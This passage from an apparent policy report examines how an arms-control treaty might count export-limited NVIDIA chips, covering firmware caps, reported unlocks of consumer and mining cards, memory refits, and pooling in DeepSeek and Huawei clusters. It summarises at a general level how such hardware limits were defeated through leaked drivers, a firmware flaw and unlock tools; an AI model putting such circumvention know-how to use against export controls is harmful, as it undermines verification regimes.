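The count of 78 blocks for the H20 comes from a single entry in the results of Geekbench 6, a speed test. NVIDIA has never published the number, as Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, noted. If the count is right, missing blocks explain only a small part of the gap between the H20 and the H100. An H100 with 78 active blocks would have a TPP of

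15,832 × 78 / 132 = 9,355.

The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 2,368. Each of its active blocks therefore does about a quarter as much AI arithmetic as an H100 block. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use the matrix cores, the H20 reaches 44 trillion operations per second and the H100 reaches 67 trillion, a difference of roughly what the missing blocks would produce. NVIDIA appears to have restricted the matrix cores separately, by a method it has not disclosed.

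Restoring 54 missing blocks on the H20 without restoring the speed of its matrix cores would raise its TPP only to about 4,000, while lifting the matrix limit alone would raise it to about 9,400. If that limit turned out to be in firmware, most of the H20's reduction would be much easier to reverse than you would expect from its block count.

Inspectors would need a test of matrix arithmetic to learn anything useful about either limit. In the Geekbench test, which measures general computing, the H20 scored 248,992 and the H100 with 132 blocks scored 352,212. The H20's score was 29% lower than that H100's, but its TPP is 85% lower.

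Before the H20's release, it was uncertain whether the chip belonged to the H100's type. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* described it as either a severely cut-down H100 or a new design. The H20's cache and memory suggest that it uses the H100's die. It has 60 megabytes of cache, the same as the complete GH100, and its 96 gigabytes of memory are consistent with six stacks of the H100's size. Its memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second is almost exactly six-fifths of the H100's 3.35. So NVIDIA seems to have turned on parts of the die in the H20 that it leaves off in the H100.

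Some of the H20's missing blocks must have been defective, but the volume of sales makes it doubtful that most were. Mujtaba gave a price of about $12,000 per chip and cited reports of up to $12 billion in revenue from NVIDIA's export variants. If all of that revenue came from the H20, NVIDIA sold about a million of them. Unless its defect rate was very high, it could hardly have found a million dies too damaged to be an H100 but sound enough to be an H20.

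#### The graphics cards

The RTX 4090D has a milder limit. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*, it has 456 matrix cores, down from 512 on the RTX 4090, with the same clock speeds and memory. An owner could in theory recover some of the lost 11% by overclocking the card (running it faster than its rating). NVIDIA evidently anticipated this, since HotHardware reported that overclocking is restricted even on cards from other manufacturers.

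The RTX 5090D V2 replaced the RTX 5090D in August 2025, with the same cores and the same limit on AI arithmetic but less memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* (2025) explained that the RTX 5090 has 16 memory channels with a two-gigabyte chip on each. The V2 appears to have four of these channels disabled, and its board has four empty places for chips. Its memory bandwidth is also a quarter lower, at 1,344 gigabytes per second instead of 1,792. Restoring the card's memory would therefore require re-enabling the four channels as well as soldering on four chips.

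NVIDIA does not appear to have launched another limited variant for China in 2026. The main change that year concerned a full product, the H200, which is an H100 with more memory. In January, the US government began to consider licences for it case by case, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The paper cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, close to the factor of 6.7 in the table. NVIDIA also denied a report that it would ship China chips based on the designs of Groq, a maker of chips for running AI models, by the end of the year, and said it had no China-specific version on its roadmap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*.

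### What owners have restored

The best-known restorations involve older products from the chipmaker AMD. From 2009, many people who bought Phenom II processors with two or three active cores found they could turn on all four. Soon afterwards, many owners of the Radeon HD 6950 graphics card raised the number of active arithmetic units from 1,408 to 1,536, the number in the more expensive HD 6970. In both products, firmware could override the limit AMD had set.

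Some Phenom IIs ran well with four cores enabled, but others crashed, presumably because AMD had disabled a defective core. Two processors with the same name and price could therefore differ in how many cores were usable, and the only way to find out was to try enabling all four. Counting both as four-core processors would have been right for one and too high for the other.

AMD's later products have been harder to restore. The Ryzen 5 7600X has six cores, which fit on one die, but some units contain an unneeded second die. Liu reports in *Latest AMD AGESA Firmware Inadvertently Disables Cores On Some Ryzen 5 7600X* that AMD fused off the second die, so owners cannot unlock more cores. AMD had done the same with some Ryzen 5 5600X and Ryzen 7 5800X processors.

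The second die came to public attention partly because a firmware update mistakenly switched off a working core in some processors with two dies. The update seemed unable to distinguish them from processors with one die. An inspector who relied on the firmware to find out what such a processor contained might also have got the wrong answer.

Clarke, Lenovo Press and Mujtaba describe no restored A800, H800 or H20, and no such case is widely known. This is some evidence that the limits hold, because AI companies in China have had strong reasons to remove them. But it is weaker evidence than the AMD record, because hobbyists bought Phenom IIs by the thousand and posted their results online. Most H800s and H20s are in the data centres of companies, which would gain nothing by announcing that they had restored their chips.

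### Cards with more memory than their maker gave them

Memory on graphics cards is the only hardware limit that people have reportedly reversed on a recent China variant. *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA*, a report by the Polish technology site Telepolis, described services in China that move the processor of an RTX 5090D V2 to a new circuit board with modified firmware. The resulting cards have up to 48 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the original card and 50% more than the RTX 5090.

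Telepolis did not publish tests of these cards, so the 48 GB figure is only a claim about capacity and doesn't show that anyone turned the four disabled channels back on. The card could have 4 GB on each of 12 channels or 3 GB on each of 16. With 12 channels, it would hold more data than an RTX 5090 but would read it no faster than an unmodified V2, assuming memory chips of the same speed.

The skills to refit cards by hand exist. For Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters visited independent repair shops in China that salvage components from the dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. This work is slower than changing software, but it doesn't need a chip factory. A state could plausibly pay to refit thousands of cards, but an inspector who opened a card would see a new circuit board.

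It is unclear how many V2 cards are available for refitting. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* cites a May 2026 Financial Times report that Chinese customs had put the card on a list of banned goods, and adds that AI developers had been using it. The card maker Colorful disputed that there had ever been a ban, according to the headline of Mujtaba (2026), *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*.

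The refit has more memory than any card in GeForce, NVIDIA's consumer line, but not more than the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card that uses the same die and has 96 gigabytes. A strict rule based on the die would use the workstation card as its reference, so comparing the China variants with the RTX 5090 underestimates their full-type count.

### Which maximum?

The same difficulty affects the H100. A type rule needs a figure for the most a type can do, and the GH100 offers several.

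NVIDIA seems never to have sold the complete design, which has 144 blocks. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, an article from the chip's launch, notes that NVIDIA's earlier server accelerators had not used their full dies either. Lynskey also lists 132 blocks for the later H200 and GH200. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, describes a 144-block version as if it were on sale. But his figures match NVIDIA's description of the full die, and NVIDIA names no product with those figures.

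| Measure | H100 SXM5 | H20 | H200 | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic blocks | 132 | 78 | 132 | 144 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 | About 17,270 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB | Six stacks of any size |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 | Depends on the stacks |
| Links (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The full design's TPP is extrapolated from the H100's at the same clock speed. The H200's TPP is based on the assumption that it does arithmetic as fast as the H100, which Lockwood thinks is the case. Counting at the full design would add 9% to every H100's TPP. The count would stay the same whatever products NVIDIA launched later, but it would include blocks that no owner has ever been able to use. It also wouldn't give a definite figure for memory, because the design fixes the number of stacks but not the capacity of each.

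Counting at the best unit sold avoids this by using a real product as the standard. It works well if the treaty limits only TPP, since the H100 is then clearly ahead of the H20. If the treaty also limits memory, neither chip is best on both measures. Treating the H20 as an H100 in every respect would undercount its memory, at 80 gigabytes instead of 96, even though the rule is meant to count every chip at its maximum.

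Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that one of NVIDIA's new chips for China, which their headline identifies as the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Memory bandwidth explains most of the difference. If the chip must read a 70-gigabyte model in full at every step, the H100 can run at most 48 steps per second and the H20 at most 57.

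A treaty could instead take the maximum on each measure separately. If the type included only the H100 and H20, every unit would count as a chip with a TPP of 15,832 and 96 gigabytes of memory, which matches neither product. Adding the H200 makes this rule give the same result as counting every unit as the best one sold, because the H200 equals or beats the other two on every measure in the table. Treaty negotiators could not rely on every type having such a product.

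Both methods also let the count rise after a chip has left the factory. If a treaty had limited memory when NVIDIA launched the H200, the count for an owner of 10,000 H100s would have risen from 800 to 1,410 terabytes without any change to the chips. A flight test under SALT II could similarly raise the count for a whole class of missiles, but the state whose count rose had carried out the test itself. With chips, a product launch in California could raise the count of every state that owned the type. A single refit in a repair shop could do the same if the rule counted every unit at the highest capability any unit had shown.

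## Can a firmware cap be removed?

A firmware cap leaves the chip's circuits intact, so removing it takes only software that the chip will accept. Hobbyists have removed several caps this way, including those on a card built on a data-centre die, though apparently not the one on the RTX 5090D. By contrast, repair shops refit graphics cards one at a time, and each refit leaves a new circuit board for an inspector to find.

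### How a cap works when the circuits are intact

When a chip starts, it loads firmware that sets, among other things, how fast its circuits may run. A maker can cap the chip by choosing a low setting. To stop owners from changing the setting, the maker signs the firmware by computing a code from it with a secret number called the signing key. The chip checks the code before it runs the firmware. If an owner has altered the firmware, the code no longer matches and the chip rejects it.

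The maker can lift such a cap at any time by signing a firmware version without it, and so can anyone who steals the signing key. A thief may not need the key, because an uncapped version that the maker signed for its own engineers would work just as well if it leaked. A flaw in the code that checks signatures can also let an outsider get past the check.

Other caps depend on the driver, which can detect a particular kind of work and slow the chip only for that work. Games then run at full speed, but the cap fails if someone disguises the restricted work. Because the driver runs on the owner's computer, the firmware also has to reject drivers that the maker did not sign.

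A power ceiling is a cruder cap that limits how many watts a card can draw, and so how fast it can run any heavy task. Owners of ordinary graphics cards can usually adjust the ceiling within a range the manufacturer allows.

Chipmakers also sell features by licence. With the Xeon server processors it launched in January 2023, Intel offered a service called On Demand. Customers could pay Intel to unlock circuits already built into the processor for jobs such as encryption and data compression.

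A cap that the maker can lift would bind the parties to a treaty unequally. The US government could order or persuade NVIDIA to unlock chips in American data centres, while China would have to break the same cap or steal a way around it. For chips from a Chinese maker, the positions would be reversed.

### The RTX 5090D

NVIDIA's specifications do not show how the company cut the RTX 5090D's AI rating by 29% without reducing the core count. Before the card went on sale, the hardware site 3DTested noted that NVIDIA had not explained how it met the export rules.

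The more detailed claims come from one user of the Chinese forum Chiphell, who posted before the card went on sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*, the user wrote that the card locks its performance after three seconds of AI or cryptocurrency work, cannot run alongside other cards, and does not let owners overclock it or change its power limit. Lilly repeated most of these claims from the same post, as did Zuhair in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090D To Feature Restricted AI and Crypto-Mining Performance*, so their articles don't corroborate it.

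A three-second lock would not explain NVIDIA's figures, because the AI rating is a theoretical peak. A card that ran at full speed for three seconds would still have the RTX 5090's peak of 3,352 trillion operations per second. US export law also uses the theoretical peak, so the card would exceed the limit. If the lock exists, the card must also have a cap that applies all the time. The ratio of the two ratings is about 0.71, so the cap does not simply halve the card's speed.

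Part of the forum post has turned out to be wrong, at least for some cards. Tony Yu, the general manager of Asus China, overclocked an RTX 5090D to 3.4 gigahertz with liquid nitrogen and a modified board, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W*. PC Games Hardware's *2.001-Watt-BIOS geleakt* (2025) reported a leak of firmware that raises the power limit of a Galax version of the card to 2,001 watts. The standard RTX 5090 is rated at 575 watts. A similar file for an ASUS version followed, according to Khan's *ASUS Unofficial XOC BIOS With 2001W Power Limit Is Now Available*.

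None of this removed the AI cap, though a higher clock speed can partly make up for one. The RTX 5090D's rated boost clock is 2.407 gigahertz. If its AI speed rises in step with the clock, a card at 3.4 gigahertz would perform

2,375 × 3.4 / 2.407 = 3,355

trillion operations per second, almost exactly the RTX 5090's rating. Nobody is likely to run a data centre on liquid nitrogen. But the RTX 5090D's TPP is only about 1% below the US limit of 4,800, so even a slight overclock would take it over.

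By early December 2026, almost two years after the card's launch, nobody appeared to have published a confirmed removal of the AI cap. This is some evidence that the cap is hard to remove, but NVIDIA replaced the card after about seven months, and owners who used it for games had little reason to try.

A newer card could give people much more reason to remove a cap. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* describes a workstation card with the same die and 21,760 cores as the RTX 5090. It cites an October 2026 Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards, and that total Chinese orders for this "export-compliant" product had passed six million. At the RTX 5090's full AI speed, the card would have a TPP of about 6,700. If it complies by staying below 4,800, NVIDIA must have limited it by some means other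 than the core count.

### Lite Hash Rate

In February 2021, NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA wanted miners to buy separate mining cards and leave the graphics cards to gamers. It later put a limiter on other cards in the series under the name Lite Hash Rate (LHR).

According to HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*, the firmware on LHR cards accepted only drivers signed by NVIDIA, and those drivers slowed the card when they detected mining. The protection first failed in March 2021, when NVIDIA mistakenly released a test driver that left out the RTX 3060's limit. The cards accepted the driver because it had a valid signature, and NVIDIA could not recall the copies already downloaded.

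Mining programs then got around the limiter on the later cards. By August 2021 they had reached about 70% of the uncapped speed, recovering two-fifths of what the limiter had removed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining capacity, released software that it said restored full speed on most LHR cards. The limiter had lasted about 15 months from its first appearance, and much less on some cards.

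LHR is probably a poor guide to a cap that applies to all AI arithmetic. It had to distinguish mining from games, so miners could defeat it by making mining look like a game. That method cannot defeat a cap that slows the matrix circuits whatever they are working on. The leaked driver is more relevant, because any cap that the maker can lift could also be lifted by the maker's mistake. HWCooling pointed out that the RTX 5090D's cap would also have to withstand attempts by a state to remove it, and a state can use espionage to obtain an unrestricted driver.

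### Power limits and blocked transfers

The RTX 4090D has fewer active cores than the RTX 4090, so its owners could make up the difference only by running the remaining cores faster. Reports conflict on how far they could overclock the card. Tom's Hardware reported that owners could raise the power limit to 600 watts and regain the lost performance, while Zuhair wrote that NVIDIA had restricted changes to the limit. TechPowerUp reported that the Chinese site Expreview overclocked one card by 200 megahertz before software stopped it, and that modified software was believed to be able to raise the power limit from 425 to 480 watts. These accounts may reflect different cards or firmware versions.

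Expreview's 200-megahertz overclock would have recovered much of the performance difference between the RTX 4090D and the RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 has 12% more cores, and 200 megahertz is about 8% of its rated boost clock of 2,520 megahertz. If performance is proportional to core count and clock speed, the overclock reduces the RTX 4090D's deficit from about 11% to 4%, though an RTX 4090 owner could overclock too. Even without overclocking, the RTX 4090D was only 5 to 6% slower in games and up to 10% slower at generating images in the tests TechPowerUp summarised.

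NVIDIA's drivers have also blocked direct transfers between consumer cards. When these transfers are blocked, data must pass through the host computer's main memory, which slows down work that several cards share. In April 2024 the American company tiny corp published a modified driver that re-enabled direct transfers on the RTX 4090. The developer Eric Hartford has since claimed that his replacement for NVIDIA's driver can bypass the block, as well as timers that slow unlicensed virtual GPUs (shares of one card that several users can rent). AI Central's *Turbocharge Your Nvidia GPU*, a blog post relaying his claims, includes no independent tests. Restoring direct transfers does not change a card's TPP, so it would not affect how the card is counted under a treaty that measures only arithmetic.

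### The half-speed cap on GeForce cards

In October 2026 hobbyists removed a much older cap on AI arithmetic. AI programs often multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results at 32 bits to reduce rounding errors. NVIDIA had limited this combination to half speed on its GeForce consumer cards. One developer, quoted in *Modder Unlocks AI Tensor Core Limits*, said that the same silicon ran at full speed in professional cards and that nearly all AI training used the capped arithmetic.

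The removal affected three generations of cards, the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. Infobae's *Modders duplican el rendimiento de IA de placas de video Nvidia* (2026) said that NVIDIA had never publicly acknowledged the limit. That seems too strong, because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* found the half-speed figures in NVIDIA's published specifications. Buyers could see that the cards were slower at this arithmetic, but not that software could make them faster.

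The developer measured a rise in the RTX 4090's peak speed from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations per second. The gains in actual work were smaller and varied a lot.

| Card or task | Gain after removal |
|---|---|
| RTX 4090, peak speed | 100% |
| RTX 4090, matrix multiplication in one owner's tests | 12–34% in one 16-bit format, up to 20% in another |
| RTX 3090 Ti, matrix multiplication | 35–94%, depending on number format |
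| RTX 3090, matrix multiplication | 25–67%, lowest on cards with a 225-watt limit |
| Image generation | 56–59% |
| Language models, reading the prompt | 14–36% |
| Language models, writing the answer | About zero |

The last two rows differ because a language model can read many words of a prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, but writes one word or part of a word at a time. It has to read its weights again for each one, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes. Power also matters because a card already at its power limit has to slow down when more of its circuits are active.

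The removal made almost no difference to the RTX 4090's TPP. The card had always reached about 331 trillion operations per second when it added up results at 16 bits, and TPP uses whichever arithmetic gives the highest result:

331 × 16 = 5,296,

or about 5,300 both before and after. An as-shipped count would therefore have included the full peak speed all along, even though the card was running most AI training at half that speed. Whether a removed cap changes the total depends on what the treaty measures.

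The developers also listed the RTX 4090D as an experimental case, with results from one card. Removing the half-speed cap would not turn it into an RTX 4090, because both cards had the cap and the RTX 4090D would still have fewer cores.

### A mining card on the A100's die

The closest case to a data-centre accelerator is the CMP 170HX, one of the mining cards that NVIDIA sold from 2021. It uses the A100's die, but with 70 active arithmetic blocks instead of 108. NVIDIA sold it with 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory. The memory stacks in the package hold far more, but the firmware disabled most of that capacity. NVIDIA also limited the card's arithmetic.

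In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) found that changing the programs that run on the card restored part of its AI performance, with the firmware still in place. In June 2026, Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a paper on a flaw in the security processor that protects the firmware. According to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, exploiting the flaw did not require NVIDIA's signing key.

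A free program based on this work was available within about two months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that the program raised the smaller version's memory from 8 to 64 gigabytes and the larger version's from 10 to 40. The larger version might allow 80 gigabytes, but owners had not confirmed this. The program also restored some of the card's arithmetic speed and doubled the speed of its connection to the host computer.

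Secondhand buyers evidently believed these results. Tom's Hardware reported that the price of a CMP 170HX rose from about $250 to over $1,000, and the Russian report *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (2026) gave a rise from $100–200 to $1,500–2,200. Buyers paid these higher prices for cards that were still locked. NVIDIA had made the CMP 170HX from dies that fell short of the A100's standard, so some of the hidden memory may be defective, and an owner can't tell until the cap is removed.

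The unlocked card was still not an A100. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, the program did not restore the fast links between cards, memory error correction, or the ability to divide the card among several users. (The article also describes a physical attack that altered the fuses on one such card and reportedly gave it 120 to 126 working blocks, so fuses are not always beyond an owner's reach.) If the software leaves the number of blocks at 70, the most it could restore is

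4,992 × 70 / 108 = 3,236

of the A100's TPP of 4,992, or about 65%. For a card unlocked in this way, the as-shipped count would be too low and the full-type count too high.

### From one card to every card

If a workshop could refit 50 graphics cards a day, 100,000 cards would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. When software can remove the cap, nearly all the work goes into finding the first method that succeeds. A data-centre operator could then apply it to every suitable chip, perhaps overnight, with the tools it already uses for driver updates.

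A method for removing a cap can spread quickly, as it did with the half-speed cap. Developers adapted the first project, which was for the RTX 30 series, to the other two generations, and another group then released a version that starts from a USB stick. Tom's Hardware's *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows* reported that the USB version covered desktop and laptop cards from all three generations. Users did not need to understand the flaw or have NVIDIA's key.

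The results varied between cards. One unusual version of the RTX 3080 Ti, for example, stayed at half speed. Many models remained untested, and the risk of damage or data corruption could also deter an operator. But a state with thousands of identical chips could test the method on a few first and then apply it to the rest.

The change also disappears when the power goes off, so users have to run the tool again each time they start the computer. This reset could help a state hide the unlock, because inspectors who restarted a chip with their own software and measured its speed would find the cap in place.

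If the undisclosed limit on the H20's matrix cores is in firmware, a single method of removing it could raise the chip's TPP from 2,368 to about 9,400. Across a million H20s, roughly the number suggested by reported revenue, the increase would equal the TPP of about 440,000 H100s. There is no evidence that this is possible, but the increase would be far larger than a workshop could produce.

### What the consumer record implies for data-centre chips

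Most of these cases involve consumer cards, and data-centre accelerators are probably harder to unlock. The developer of the first half-speed tool, who uses the name Zagitta, said that Hopper cards (the H20's generation) and Blackwell cards (the RTX 5090D's) were out of scope for the approach. The USB version doesn't support the A100's die either. No one is publicly known to have removed the cap on an H20 or H800.

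An operator training a large model would also need a more reliable unlock than a hobbyist does. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and one that hangs can interrupt the whole job. One of the October projects warned that its software could hang a computer, corrupt data or damage the card. Owners of the CMP 170HX had little to lose by experimenting because the card was old and cheap by 2026, but a company that had paid $12,000 for an H20 would be more careful.

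The argument for the opposite reading is that a university researcher and a few volunteers defeated protections that NVIDIA had designed, on a die it had sold for data centres. An intelligence service could put far more people on the problem, buy chips to destroy in testing, and try to steal a key or an unrestricted firmware version. It would keep any success secret, so the public record is weak evidence of what states have achieved.

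The half-speed cap lasted eight years on the RTX 20 series and about four on the RTX 40 series, and the memory cap on the CMP 170HX lasted about five. The caps may have lasted this long because NVIDIA's protection was strong, or because few people tried to break it until AI made the cards valuable. The cards then lost their caps within a few months of each other, after one flaw was published. A maker can correct a flaw in its next chip, but it may not be able to correct it in chips already sold if their owners can keep the old firmware.

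The record makes it risky to assume that a firmware cap will hold for the length of a treaty, which might be ten years or more, although it doesn't establish that anyone can unlock an H20 or an RTX 5090D. A state would need only one copy of a working unlock for all its chips, whereas its stockpile limits how many warheads it can put back on its missiles.

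## Does pooling limited chips justify counting them at full capability?

An owner who can't unlock a limited chip can still buy more of them and link them together, but this doesn't unlock any of the chips, so it doesn't justify a treaty counting each one as a full chip. Analysts often raise pooling when a government considers selling limited chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared several NVIDIA chips, including the H20, and argued that per-chip figures have limited strategic relevance if buyers can network the chips into clusters.

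### Pooling and unlocking

Unlocking raises what a single chip can do, while pooling links chips that remain limited so that they work on one job. This difference affects the highest total TPP an owner could get from 1,000 H20s.

| What the owner does with 1,000 H20s | Highest possible total TPP |
|---|---|
| Runs them separately | 2.4 million |
| Links them into one system | 2.4 million |
| Lifts the limit on their matrix cores | 9.4 million |
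| Also restores the missing blocks | 15.8 million |

Nobody is publicly known to have done either of the last two. Linking the chips is routine, and it matters a lot to the owner because 1,000 separate chips can run 1,000 small jobs but can't train a large model. But a linked pool can at best do as much arithmetic as its chips could do separately, and it usually does less because some chips are waiting for data.

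### How DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s

The best-known pool of limited chips belongs to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) wrote that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

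The H800's slower NVLink, which connects chips in the same server, mattered because DeepSeek-V3 needs a lot of communication between chips. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token goes through eight of them, plus a separate expert that processes every token. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel between chips.

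With this arrangement, communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had done one after the other, training could have taken up to twice as long, or roughly 5.6 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay with a schedule it calls DualPipe, which feeds small batches of data into the model from both ends. While a chip calculates for one batch, it exchanges data for another. DualPipe used some extra memory because it keeps two copies of the model's weights. It also left less capacity for arithmetic, because 20 of each chip's 132 blocks handled communication.

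The engineers also changed the model to suit the network. InfiniBand, the network between servers, carried 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, and NVLink, which connected the chips within a server, carried about 160 in one direction. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, the token would cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to at most four servers. The token crossed InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passed it on to the chips that held its experts.

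These figures suggest that the slower NVLink was not the main obstacle. In the time InfiniBand took to deliver one token to a server, NVLink could pass on 3.2 copies (160 / 50). With eight experts in four servers, it needed to pass on only two on average. A full-speed H100 would have waited for the same InfiniBand network.

The export limit did restrict DeepSeek's choices. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient on the slower NVLink. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication among several chips, which then have to exchange results very often. The company also had to work harder on its software. Nobody has published a matching run on H100s, so the number of extra GPU-hours the slower links required is unknown.

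DeepSeek's success says little about the choice between the two counts, at least if the treaty measures TPP. Zhao and colleagues reported that each chip sustained 432 trillion operations per second, or 43.7% of its 16-bit peak. The peak is therefore about 988 trillion, practically the same as the H100's. Under either count, the cluster's TPP is

2,048 × 15,832 = 32.4 million.

Slow links matter more when a model has to answer quickly. Zhao and colleagues worked out how fast DeepSeek-V3 could write for one user if communication were the only constraint. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts. Sending about 7,000 numbers per token takes one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over InfiniBand, this takes

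(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 billion = 121 microseconds.

Two such exchanges in each of 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds in total, which limits the model to about 67 tokens per second. On NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 chips share links of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are calculated, not measured. A cluster of H100s joined by the same InfiniBand network would also be limited to 67, so the gap depends mostly on how many chips share the fast links.

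### Huawei's 384 chips against NVIDIA's 72

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links many weaker chips with fast connections. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910 chips in 16 racks, four of which hold only communication equipment. According to the paper, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, so software can treat the whole system as one very large machine.

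Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the CloudMatrix 384's speed at 300 quadrillion dense 16-bit operations per second, with each chip about a third as fast as an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 reaches 180 quadrillion, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Huawei gave its system's power draw as 559 kilowatts, almost four times that of the NVIDIA rack.

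| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Dense 16-bit speed (quadrillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 |
| TPP per chip, from that speed | 12,500 | 40,000 |
| Total TPP | 4.8 million | 2.9 million |
| Power | 559 kW | About 140 kW |

Huawei's own test results fit the speed estimate. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens per second per chip while generating text with DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3. They reported this as 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak speed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per chip, or a TPP of about 12,000.

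The comparison depends on the job. As heise online noted, NVIDIA's rack is faster when it works with shorter numbers. The Ascend chip handles 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so a model that runs well at 4 bits might be faster on the NVIDIA rack. Response time also matters. When Zuo and colleagues required the Ascend system to produce each token in under 15 milliseconds instead of 50, its output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second per chip.

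The Ascend 910 was Huawei's flagship AI chip of 2024, not a limited variant of a better product, so a type rule would leave its count at about 12,500. Yet Huawei pooled these chips into a system, and adding them up as shipped already gives it a total two-thirds higher than the NVIDIA rack's. If pooling were a reason to raise the H20's count, it would also be a reason to raise the Ascend's, and there would be no obvious figure to raise it to.

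Pooling also uses up Huawei's limited supply of chips. Each CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many as the rack it competes with. In a 2026 Hudson Institute publication, Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips that year, compared with US production of 6.89 million. Linking Huawei's chips makes some very large systems possible but doesn't narrow that gap.

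### How many H20s equal 1,000 H100s?

On TPP alone, the answer is

1,000 × 15,832 / 2,368 = 6,686.

But TPP measures only one of the things an owner might need, and the number changes a lot for the others. The power figures below assume the usually listed 400 watts per H20. At 700 watts each, 1,000 H100s draw 0.70 megawatts.

| What the H20s have to match | H20s needed | Power (chips only) |
|---|---|---|
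| TPP | 6,686 | 2.7 MW |
| Total link speed | 1,000 | 0.40 MW |
| Memory bandwidth | 838 | 0.34 MW |
| Memory capacity | 834 | 0.33 MW |

Owners who want to train a large model are near the top of the table, while those who want to run a finished model are often near the bottom. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H20's faster memory lets it generate answers at a peak of 20% more tokens per second than the H100, with 25% less delay between tokens when it serves few users at once. For running finished models, 6,686 H20s would replace about 8,000 H100s.

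Communication losses could push the training number either way. The H20 has the H100's full link speed but does much less arithmetic, so it has 6.7 times as much link capacity for each operation. Chips in the same server should therefore spend less time waiting for each other. But with eight chips per server, the job now needs 836 servers instead of 125, and more of the traffic has to cross the slower network between them. Suppose the H100s reach 40% of their peak speed. If the H20s reached 50%, the owner would need about 5,300 of them, and if they reached only 30%, about 8,900. (These percentages are invented.)

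A larger cluster also breaks down more often. Zhao and colleagues point out that the chance of a single failure grows in proportion to the size of the system, and one failed chip can force a costly restart. If H20s are as reliable as H100s, a cluster of 6,686 H20s will have 6.7 times as many chip failures as a cluster of 1,000 H100s.

The H20s would be expensive too. At about $12,000 each, 6,686 of them would cost $80 million, or $80,000 for every H100 they replace, far more than an H100 usually sells for. The extra cost would be much smaller with other limited chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster built from B30As, a version of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip proposed for China, would cost only about 20% more than a cluster of B300s with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth.

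Chinese companies bought H20s in large numbers anyway, since they couldn't legally import H100s. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reported pending orders for over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. Their combined TPP equals that of about 194,000 H100s. *The H20 Problem* also claimed that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. This suggests that at least one company thought pooled H20s were good enough for training, but we can't tell how efficient they were without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run.

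### Which counting rules does pooling defeat?

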